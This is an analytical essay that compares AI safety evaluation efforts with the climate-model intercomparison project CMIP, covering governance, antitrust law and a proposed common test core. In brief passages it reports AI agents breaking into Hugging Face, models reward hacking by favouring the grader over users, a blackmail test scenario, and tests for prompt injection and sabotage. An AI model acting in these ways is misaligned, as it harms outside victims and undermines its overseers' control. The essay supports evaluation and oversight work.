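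The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares the companies themselves, using grades from a panel of reviewers. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it uses a broad set of tests and works with outside testers. Mistral came last overall, and xAI and DeepSeek also failed. An index like this can shame a company into testing more, but a hospital can't use it to find out which AI model gives worse advice, because the reviewers grade what companies do and publish.

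### Sharing information and planning to do more

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and other companies joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities in their AI models, threats from people who misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. This lets a company warn its competitors about a new way round safety filters within days. But the members choose what to share, there is no common test, and the public doesn't see the exchanges.

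The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form would have more power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to proceed without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves.

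The planners have not decided whether the authority would run any tests. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Some planners want to supplement the tests that CAISI, a US government centre, already runs, because they doubt that CAISI has enough resources. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much.

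In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments backed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, promised to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

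Google DeepMind has worked on how to test a private model with private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure computing environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. If the method keeps the tester's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the tester, rival companies could take the same secret test without developer and tester having to trust each other. A pilot by one company can't show whether its competitors would accept such a test.

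### The efforts against the five elements of CMIP

| Effort | Common experiments | One output format | Open archive | Analysis by outsiders | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Partly | No | No (excerpts) | No | No |
| International network | Partly | Partly | No (reports) | No | No |
| UK cyber ranges | Yes | Partly | No (averages) | No | Yes |
| AILuminate | Yes | Partly | No (grades) | No | Partly |
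| METR time horizons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Epoch AI benchmarks | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| ARC Prize | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Gray Swan tracker | Yes | Partly | No (scores) | No | Too new |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | No | No | No |

The 2025 exercise gets "partly" for common experiments because each report used most of the same tests on all six models, but the two reports used different tests. Several tests also varied between models. Anthropic had to modify its blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI left out some tests because the two companies structure a model's instructions differently. The network gets "partly" because its members shared tasks and methods but tested few models.

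None of these efforts fully meets the format criterion. Each independent tester reports its own results consistently, so a reader can compare two models on METR's chart or two grades from AILuminate. But nobody can run one script over all the testers' records, as researchers can with CMIP output.

Epoch comes closest to an open archive. Its logs let outsiders check whether a model got a question wrong or the scoring software misread a right answer. But Epoch covers only the benchmarks it selects, and it can't publish the answers to the hardest ones without spoiling those benchmarks. METR's records of individual runs let outsiders refit the curve behind its time-horizon estimates and see whether the estimates change, but the records don't show why a run failed.

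For so young a field, these evaluations are surprisingly good at comparing models over time. METR can add new tasks and still compare new models with old ones because its scale is human working time. The UK institute can repeat the same 32 steps with each new model. ARC Prize is rated "partly" because it introduces a harder set of puzzles as models approach the top of the old one, and scores can't be converted between sets. The network changed its subject from round to round, so its second and third rounds can't be compared to see whether models improved.

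Under CMIP, modelling centres run an agreed set of tests on their own models and publish the results. None of these efforts has involved several AI developers doing the same. The closest attempt by developers was the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, in which each company brought its own tests.

### Whether the existing efforts are enough

Some people would say that this is no loss. Climate scientists depend on a shared archive, but anyone can pay to query most frontier AI models the day they go on sale, so outsiders can collect fresh answers instead of relying on the developers'. They also don't need the developers' consent, so Gray Swan can rank Grok, Gemini and Chinese open models whose makers might never join a common programme. Having several testers also protects against the mistakes of any one of them.

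Bowman and colleagues, who took part in the 2025 exercise as developers, were glad they did, but expected such coordinated efforts to remain a small part of their safety testing because the work took a lot of organising and needed people who knew the other company's models. They thought it would often be more practical to release test materials openly for anyone to run.

This argument is good for models already on sale and questions the public version will answer. A buyer choosing between two chatbots probably has enough information already. The argument is much weaker for deciding whether to release a new model, because outsiders can't buy a model before its release. Public access also doesn't help much with tests that need the filters off, as the 2025 exercise did.

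Rerunning a test also costs money. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, a cyber range attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $500, so ten attempts with each of six models cost $30,000. An archived transcript costs almost nothing to read and remains available after the developer withdraws the model.

Outsiders with special access could fill some of these gaps, but that access may come with new restrictions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion in October 2026 included barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working inside another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, though it reserves the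 right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts confidential material but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

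## Why climate centres take part and whether AI developers would

Joining CMIP is voluntary, and it takes staff time and months on a supercomputer. Modelling centres join because they get practical help, they learn where their models are wrong, and their governments expect it. Their scientists also get some credit. Frontier AI developers share a few of these motives, but they also have customers, shareholders and trade secrets to think about.

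### Help with computing and data

The Livermore programme's free computer time was a good reason to join AMIP. The programme also agreed to store the output of CMIP1 and later CMIP3, as Durack and colleagues recount, so a group could share its results without building its own archive.

A similar offer would mean little to OpenAI or Google, which have far more computing power than any public testing body. AI developers tend to help their testers instead. According to thezvi, OpenAI is supplying Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, with the tools and computing power for its tests. Governments could offer tests that draw on their classified knowledge about weapons. A company that fears its AI model could help someone build a weapon has reason to want those tests.

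### Finding one's own errors

Before CMIP existed, comparisons had already exposed serious errors in climate models. In the early 1980s, scientists compared the computer codes that calculate how heat radiation passes through the atmosphere. Durack and colleagues report that the codes disagreed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre for clear skies. That is roughly 8 to 18 times the effect the models were meant to study, since doubling carbon dioxide changes the Earth's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre. Later in the decade, the FANGIO project imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 atmosphere models and traced most of their disagreement about climate sensitivity to clouds.

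A centre can see from weather records that its own model produces too much rain, but it needs other centres' output to find out whether their models all make the same mistake. AMIP's organisers hoped that knowing which errors models shared would help modellers decide which to fix first.

AI developers have this motive too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier findings from the group's joint work with OpenAI. One was that, during reinforcement learning, AI models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to want over what users had asked for. Any developer would want to know that before release.

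But a developer can learn about its errors without telling anyone else. Climate centres get free analysis from hundreds of outside scientists because they publish their output. An AI company can pay for analysis or invite a few specialists in. For example, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will examine OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for the work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. A developer that wants to find errors therefore has a reason to hire good testers, but only a weak reason to join a public comparison.

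### Governments and investors

According to Dunne and colleagues, CMIP has played a central role in every IPCC report since the project began. A government that pays for a modelling centre often also sends delegates to approve those reports, and it can see whether its centre's model appears in them. Funders have also used the data directly. The US Department of Energy, which paid for the Livermore programme, drew on an extended version of CMIP2 to appraise climate models. By the time scientists planned CMIP3, climate researchers expected data to be open, and a centre that kept its output private would have had to explain why.

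Nobody forces climate centres to take part, but the people who set their budgets want them to, so their participation is only partly voluntary.

Frontier developers answer to investors, who would like to know if a company's AI models are likely to cause a disaster but would lose money if bad test results came out just before a share sale. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more.

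### Scientific credit

Credit is the weakest of the centres' motives. Dunne and colleagues, who designed CMIP7, complain that modelling groups bear most of the burden while the people who analyse the data get the credit in the scientific literature. A team may spend years on a model and months running the experiments, and then a researcher elsewhere downloads the output and writes the paper. The problem has grown as more people use CMIP for practical purposes such as planning flood defences, which bring modellers fewer citations than discoveries do. Some climate scientists think a permanent service should take over the routine work, but Dunne and colleagues point out that no centre or country yet has the means to run one.

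In CMIP6 the organisers tried to correct the imbalance by making the data citable. The German Climate Computing Center registered digital object identifiers (DOIs) for each model's datasets, the same permanent codes that journals use for articles. A paper can then list a centre's data among its references. But a study that uses a historical run and a future scenario from 30 models needs 60 references for the data alone. Some authors put such long lists in a supplement, where citation counts may miss them. A hiring committee may also value a dataset less than an article.

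Citations would do even less for an AI developer. A company would not want to be cited in a paper showing that its model lies to users. Companies care about coming first. In CMIP no centre officially wins, but journalists would rank AI models on a common test, and a developer expecting to come fifth might prefer not to enter.

In theory, customers could make companies publish their scores. Suppose that scores on a common test are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that customers assume a company that doesn't publish has an average score of 50. Companies that scored above 50 will publish. Customers will then assume that the rest scored 25 on average, so companies that scored between 25 and 50 will publish too. If this continues, nearly every company ends up publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if customers notice which companies haven't published and those companies have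 no respectable excuse. AI companies have two excuses, because transcripts can contain dangerous information and commercial secrets.

### Customers and liability

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that AI companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour. As Clubic summarises his view, consumers won't buy a dangerous product, so a careless company will fall behind. This is reasonable for harms to the buyer, because a firm whose AI assistant deletes its files will look for another assistant, and would probably welcome a common test to help it choose. The argument is weaker for harms to other people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, and someone using ChatGPT to write letters had no practical reason to switch.

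Courts can make companies pay for harm to outsiders. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No modelling centre has faced a lawsuit of comparable scale over a bad rainfall projection.

The threat of lawsuits could discourage the first developers from joining a shared evaluation but encourage later ones. If a company published results in which its AI model attempted break-ins in 1% of test runs, and then released that model, a victim's lawyer could use the results to show that the company had known about the danger. That gives companies a reason to keep test results private. But if most of the industry used the same test, a company that had skipped it would look careless in court, and one that had done well could cite its score.

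### Trade secrets and competition law

A climate centre loses almost nothing when a rival downloads its simulated temperatures. An AI developer sells its model's answers, and a rival could train a competing model on a large collection of them. That risk is a reason to publish only a modest number of transcripts, but a poor reason to publish none. Developers already give outsiders access to much more sensitive material. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) describes giving the METR team employee-like access, whereas a common protocol would require only outputs and test settings.

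Competition law is a more complicated obstacle, which publicly funded climate centres hardly have to think about. The US Sherman Act forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Dario Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver.

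Common testing is easier to defend under antitrust law than the joint slowdown Amodei had in mind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that current and former US officials broadly agree that existing law leaves room for joint safety testing. They often cite a 2014 policy statement that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks. The legal risk rises when rivals discuss release dates, training budgets or the capabilities of unfinished products.

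A CMIP for AI would probably be safest legally if companies published their results once a model was on sale. If they privately exchanged results on unreleased models, each would learn how strong its rivals' next products were. If they also agreed to hold back any model that failed the tests, a plaintiff could call that a restriction of output.

Companies can also get into trouble by agreeing to do too little. Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. AI developers would take a similar risk if they promised each other to run only the common tests.

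The law offers some protection in advance. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, as only a partial safe harbour, because it limits damages for ventures that notify the government but does not make them immune. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched this service in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987.

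Private plaintiffs don't have to follow the department's view. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress. A cautious company lawyer might advise against any joint project while that case is open, even one that regulators would accept.

### Embedded evaluators

Developers have volunteered a lot since the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most generous so far. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Infobae reports that Anthropic can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories, but that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews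 and need the company's approval to publish.

Public attention seems to have helped. According to Reuters, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have shifted its position in some of the talks, and a week later it announced the terms with METR.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more restricted. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessor groups seem allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

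Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms. These differences also make it harder to compare companies. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will look at what happens inside the models. None of these projects will produce a number that could be compared with one from Anthropic.

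METR comes closest to providing a comparison because it works with both companies. If it ran the same assessment at each, readers would have two results from one method. But OpenAI has said that its version will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, so the two reports may differ in scope.

Evaluators haven't asked for a common test either. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier companies to take part and to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute each developer's own safety claims. This makes sense for checking one company, but if two companies make different claims, their evaluators will do different work.

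### The White House Accord and the new laws

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

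Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. As it stands, the Accord will produce six separate audits. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a common test could come out of those meetings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns of their own. The law firm also describes a wave of state laws on safety plans, incident reports and audits. These laws, and the European Union's, differ in how much they would help anyone compare companies:

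| Law | Main duties for large developers | Comparable results? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety audits | No, separate audits |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Partly, through incident reports |
| California law of 2025 | Publish a safety plan and model reports, and report serious incidents | Partly, through incident reports |
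| California laws of 2026 | None of this kind; they create a process for validating AI auditors | No, though audits may become more alike |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models with standardised protocols and report serious incidents | Possibly, but mainly for regulators |

Incident reports are the nearest thing to common data in the American laws, because every company in a state has to use the same definition of an incident. The counts would still need careful interpretation, because a company that monitors its AI agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, and a company with ten times as many users will have more to find. CMIP avoids this problem by giving every model the same conditions.

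The EU's law goes furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. If European regulators chose one protocol, every developer selling such a model in Europe would have to follow it, including companies that would never have volunteered. So far companies have much freedom in choosing their tests, and they send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office rather than an open archive, so the public could not compare companies as the AI Office could.

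The US Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent outside evaluation. No US law currently requires two developers to run the same test and publish the results.

### If a leading developer stays out

CMIP can do without any one centre. Suppose the 49 centres of CMIP6 each contributed one model, with an average climate sensitivity of 3.0°C, and a fiftieth centre, whose model had a sensitivity of 5.0°C, stayed away. Including that model would have raised the average only to 3.04°C. Scientists would miss the new top of the range, which matters, but they would still have most of the evidence.

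AI has only a handful of leading developers, and most of the danger may come from one of them. Suppose five developers each report two serious incidents a year to a common archive, while a sixth has 30 and reports none. The archive would contain only 10 of the 40 incidents. Readers could learn little about the sixth company's models from the other five's good results, and could easily conclude that the industry was safer than it is.

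A company that stays out may also gain an advantage, because it can ship its next model sooner while its competitors spend time on the tests and publish their failures. No climate centre gets ahead in this way by skipping a phase of CMIP.

The signatures on existing agreements suggest that at least one developer will stay out. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House Accord and the Paris call of November 2026. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Mistral and Cohere signed only the Paris call. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, although the law behind the code still applies to the company. No Chinese developer signed either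 2026 agreement.

If a developer doesn't take part, the problem is manageable for models already on sale, because outsiders can test those without its help. Volunteers could probably start an archive of these results, and three or four companies would be enough to make it useful. Unreleased models are harder to cover, because a developer has the most to lose by showing a bad one. The climate record gives little support for relying on volunteers here, since the centres that volunteered were mostly publicly funded and had no product to protect. A government could require the tests from companies that sell to it, or require them by law, as the EU has begun to do. Companies would then lose something by staying out too.

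## Who sets the common experiments

If the leading AI developers agreed to run common tests, somebody would still have to choose them, and the choice would affect which companies looked good. In CMIP, committees of scientists choose the experiments, and many of those scientists work for the centres that will run them.

### The committees behind CMIP

CMIP is a project of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which the World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO's oceanographic commission and the International Science Council sponsor. The programme sets broad research goals but can't order a modelling centre to run anything. Four bodies do the more detailed work:

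| Body | Since | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group on Coupled Modelling | 1997 | Endorses the experiments and approves new members of the CMIP Panel |
| CMIP Panel | 1995 | Designs the experiments and recommends them to the working group |
| Infrastructure panel | 2014 | Sets rules for file formats, variable names and archiving |
| International Project Office | 2022 | Supports the committees and runs consultations |

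The CMIP Panel is older than the working group above it. According to Durack and colleagues, an earlier steering group set up the Panel to plan CMIP1, and scientists created the working group in April 1997 because CMIP had grown enough to need one. When the working group endorsed CMIP3 in 2003, its members represented the contributing modelling centres. The project office, which the European Space Agency hosts at Harwell in England, has no vote.

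A call for new Panel members (CMIP, 2025) describes the working group as the decision-making body, but the Panel and its task teams do most of the design work. *CMIP Annual Report 2023-2024* (Dingley, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for CMIP7. During 2023, a task team drew up a list of possible experiments with help from specialist projects and users of the data. The Panel sent a first version to the modelling centres in December and invited public comments in February 2024. It settled the list at a meeting in Hamburg in March, and the working group endorsed it later that week.

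Panel members are unpaid and serve an initial term of up to four years, which can be extended at most twice, by two years each time. Most of the Panel's chairs have come from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory or the UK Met Office, all of which build climate models. When the Panel advertised two places for scientists from regions it had never represented, it received more than 40 strong applications and chose scientists from Benin and Mexico.

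The modelling centres therefore have a large say in the tests used on their own models. As one safeguard, the Panel and the infrastructure panel publish a log of the proposals they have considered, including the ones they rejected. As another, WCRP (2024) requires members of the infrastructure panel to disclose anything that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. Before each phase, the organisers also ask the centres whether they want another one. No committee can override their answer, and Durack and colleagues write that CMIP would end if the centres thought it wasn't worth the effort.

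The WCRP recently reorganised these bodies, and all of them now belong to a larger project called Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO). Under terms that WCRP (2025) published in October, the infrastructure panel answers to ESMO's steering group, not to the working group. WCRP's April 2026 presentation, *Earth System Modelling & Observations*, lists CMIP beside the working group instead of beneath it. It also announces a "relaunch" of the working group, with new members and an open forum where modelling centres can discuss how they develop their models. It is unclear whether the working group will keep the final say over experiments.

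John Dunne, a co-chair of the Panel, told the WCRP's scientific committee that CMIP planned to add separate panels for input data and for the software that evaluates new results. In his slides, *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*, he also asked whether CMIP can keep its present structure if it turns from a research project into a regular service, but he offered no answer (Dunne, 2026).

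### The experiments that every model runs

The DECK, CMIP's compulsory set of baseline experiments, consisted of four in CMIP6, and centres also had to do a historical run. For CMIP7, Dunne and colleagues moved the historical run into the DECK and added three short runs, for a total of eight.

| Experiment | What the modellers do | Simulated years in CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sea surface | Give the simulated atmosphere the sea temperatures measured since 1979 | 43 |
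| Pre-industrial control | Keep all outside influences constant at 1850 levels | 400 or more |
| Sudden quadrupling | Raise carbon dioxide to four times its 1850 level in one step | 300 |
| 1% yearly rise | Increase carbon dioxide by 1% a year | 150 |
| Historical run | Apply estimates of the real influences from 1850 to 2021 | 172 |
| Three forcing runs | Hold the sea at pre-industrial temperatures and change the gases and aerosols | 30 each |

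The fixed-sea experiment is the old AMIP experiment, extended to 2021. If a coupled model produces too much rain over Indonesia, its simulated ocean could be too warm or its clouds could be wrong. If the model is given real sea temperatures instead, any remaining error must come from the atmosphere, the land or the way they interact.

The pre-industrial control shows how much the simulated climate varies when nothing outside it changes. It also shows drift, a slow warming or cooling that occurs because the deep ocean takes centuries to settle. If the control warms by 0.1°C in a century and an experiment that started from it warms by 2.1°C, scientists subtract the drift and attribute 2.0°C to the extra carbon dioxide. The control therefore has to run at least as long as any experiment compared with it.

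Scientists use the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from one doubling. Let N be the energy imbalance, in watts per square metre, and ΔT the warming so far. Then approximately N = F − λΔT, where F is the initial imbalance caused by the carbon dioxide and λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. Plotting N against ΔT for each year gives a rough line, and warming stops where N reaches zero, at ΔT = F/λ. If F is 8 and λ is 1.25, the final warming is 6.4°C. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the climate sensitivity is about half of that, or 3.2°C. In many models the points bend away from the line, and Dunne and colleagues now recommend running the experiment for 300 years instead of 150 to get a more reliable estimate.

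In the run where carbon dioxide rises 1% a year, the warming at the time of doubling is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the ocean is still taking up heat. This warming is a better guide than the climate sensitivity to the coming decades, when carbon dioxide will probably still be rising.

Scientists can compare the historical run with measurements, but they keep revising the estimates of past pollution and land use that it takes as input. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) therefore keeps the historical run out of the DECK and labels each version by its phase, as in "CMIP5 historical". Otherwise a reader might mistake a change in the input data for a change in the models.

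The forcing runs address a problem that CMIP5 left unsolved. The same increase in carbon dioxide produces a different forcing, F, in different models because their radiation calculations differ. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, one model might have F = 4 and λ = 1.33 and another F = 3 and λ = 1, so both would warm by about 3°C, but for different reasons. When modellers hold the sea at pre-industrial temperatures, the planet can hardly warm, so the remaining change in its energy balance measures F directly. They run this experiment with 1850 conditions, with present-day human influences and with quadrupled carbon dioxide.

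In CMIP7, a centre can also enter a model that takes in carbon dioxide emissions and calculates the concentration. This is a harder test, since errors in the model's carbon cycle also affect the result. In CMIP6, the concentrations calculated this way ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high by 2014.

Eyring and colleagues chose DECK experiments that would provide continuity between phases, change as little as possible, be well established, and depend little on the scientific aims of any one phase. By "well established" they meant, among other things, that centres already ran them while developing a new model. The eight CMIP7 experiments total about 1,150 simulated years, which would be a heavy demand if centres did not need most of the results themselves.

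The forcing runs fit this pattern less well. CMIP6 only encouraged centres to do them, but CMIP7 made them compulsory because scientists couldn't explain the differences between models without these runs. The organisers were willing to require more work when the missing evidence mattered enough.

It is somewhat unclear how compulsory the DECK now is. CMIP told modellers that each CMIP6 model "must" contribute the baseline runs. Its CMIP7 guidance uses the word "encouraged", although Dunne and colleagues call the DECK mandatory. The archive's requirements are firmer, because a centre can't publish its output there until it has registered and documented the model.

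### A free menu and the eight-group rule

Many centres felt obliged to run every experiment in CMIP5. In CMIP6, a centre that had done the baseline runs could choose which specialist projects to join, if any. Each project covered a topic such as clouds or the carbon cycle.

The CMIP Panel decided which projects to endorse. It received close to 30 proposals, initially endorsed 21, and asked some of the others to merge with projects that had similar aims. Representatives of the centres and the projects had agreed on ten criteria for endorsement at a meeting in Grainau, Germany, in October 2014. About eight centres had to commit to running a project's top-priority experiments and providing the output needed to answer at least one of its scientific questions. In most cases, more than one centre also had to have already run each of those experiments, which helped to expose unclear instructions.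 Project organisers had to explain how they would analyse the data and consider writing a paper with the modelling groups.

Proposing an experiment is easy when other groups have to run it, so the eight-group rule made proposers find out whether others were willing to. It also ensured that there would be enough models for a useful comparison. In the end, at least ten centres expressed interest in each endorsed project.

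But the eight-group rule applied to one project at a time, so a centre could reasonably agree to each of a dozen projects and then find that together they were too much. Dunne and colleagues report that the burden on centres grew considerably, partly because they wanted to finish everything in time for the IPCC. In CMIP7 the Panel stopped endorsing whole projects and began picking individual experiments from them, so the rule no longer determines which experiments are included.

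### What a common core for AI might contain

By the criteria of Eyring and colleagues, a core for AI should consist of tests that developers already run, that can stay much the same for years, and that don't depend on whatever worries people most this year. The following list is the author's own illustration and not a published proposal:

1. Software repair, scored with hidden checks.
2. Difficult questions in many subjects, which the AI model answers without any tools.
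3. A mixture of harmful and harmless requests, to measure both wrongful help and needless refusals.
4. Resistance to prompt injection through web pages and emails.
5. An attack on a simulated computer network with a fixed token budget.
6. Reward hacking, on tasks with a known loophole in the scoring.

Large developers already run most of these kinds of tests, often before release, and report some results in system cards. The main additional work would be agreeing on the tasks and the harness, then publishing the answers.

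Some ideas from the DECK would carry over. Repeating each test several times without changes would serve as a control run, showing how much the scores vary by chance. Running the network attack at both 10 million and 100 million tokens would show how strongly each AI model responds to more resources, as the carbon dioxide runs do for a climate model's response to forcing. Developers could also run the harmful requests with the product's safety filters on and off. Like the fixed-sea experiment, this would show which part of the system is responsible for a result. If somebody steals an AI model's weights, a model that refuses only when the filters are on is a bigger worry than one that also refuses without them.

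The experiment that raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year has remained useful since CMIP2 because no climate model can "pass" it, whereas a set of software faults becomes much less useful once every AI model can repair them. An AI core would therefore have to keep its procedure fixed but change its questions from time to time, labelling each set as CMIP labels its historical runs. At each change, developers would run both the old and new sets on the same AI models for one round. If a model scored 85% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, readers could tell that a later 60% on the new set did not mean the model had got worse.

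A rule that favours tests developers already run is likely to favour the tests they are comfortable with. Few companies might already have a good test of whether an AI model sabotages safety research, for example. As with the climate forcing runs, a new test could be optional in one round and compulsory in the next if it proves informative.

The eight-group rule would need more adjustment. Eight is about 16% of the 49 centres in CMIP6, and 16% of six frontier developers is one company, which is too few for a comparison. Requiring three of the six would allow a modest comparison, but any four companies could then block a test by declining to run it. A climate centre that turns down a project on clouds probably lacks the time or the staff, whereas an AI developer might turn down a test because it expects a bad score. A threshold like this seems reasonable for choosing optional research tests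 but not compulsory safety tests.

The requirement that more than one group must already have tried an experiment would suit AI better. In the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic had to modify its blackmail scenario for two of OpenAI's models. If two developers had to try every test before it joined the core, they would probably find most such problems in time to fix them.

### Who would hold the vote

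Copying CMIP exactly would give AI developers most of the votes. This works fairly well in climate science, where no centre earns money from an easy experiment. For AI, the companies' power would depend largely on who hosts the comparison.

| Possible host | Who would probably vote | Main attraction | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government institutes | Nine countries and the EU | The voters have no AI model to sell | Governments may protect their own companies |
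| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | They know the tests and could start soon | They could leave out tests they expect to fail |
| MLCommons | Companies and universities | Many voters don't build frontier AI models | Some members sell chips to the companies that do |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders | It could tie the tests to accredited audits | Other developers would face rules they did not write |

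Government institutes have the strongest claim to choose safety tests, since they answer to the public that would suffer if an AI model caused serious harm. But if each member of the network had one vote, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, could be outvoted on tests of its own companies. It might then leave, or tell those companies to ignore the result. The network also does not include China.

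The Frontier Model Forum is closest to CMIP in that the participants would choose the tests. Its members could guard against agreeing on easy tests by letting each company nominate one that all the others had to run. Each company would have a strong incentive to nominate a test on which its rivals did badly, so the resulting set might be tougher than a negotiated one.

MLCommons has the most relevant experience. In MLPerf, its benchmark for AI hardware, companies run agreed tests on their own systems and submit the results with their code, and competitors can examine the submissions before publication. A common protocol for AI models would need a process much like this. But companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter, so they can skip the ones they would do badly on. A core set of tests for AI models would have to be mandatory.

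The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is modeled on FINRA, which answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and people from outside the industry outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Without a regulator above it or a public majority on its board, the planned authority would be much more like the Frontier Model Forum than like FINRA.

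Climate science has little experience of giving companies a vote. In 2026 ESMO asked the WCRP's scientific committee what to do about steering-group members from the private sector. According to the WCRP record, the committee promised guidance that would include background checks where necessary and a duty to declare conflicts of interest. Declarations alone would achieve little in AI, because a developer's employees would have the same obvious conflict on nearly every question.

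One solution would be to divide the decisions, as CMIP does when one panel designs experiments and another sets the file formats. The government network could have the final say over the compulsory core, after consulting developers and then the public, as the CMIP Panel did for CMIP7. MLCommons could maintain the harness and the rules for submitting results, and developers could add optional tests when enough of them wanted to. A public log of rejected proposals would show whether the institutes had dropped a test after a company complained.

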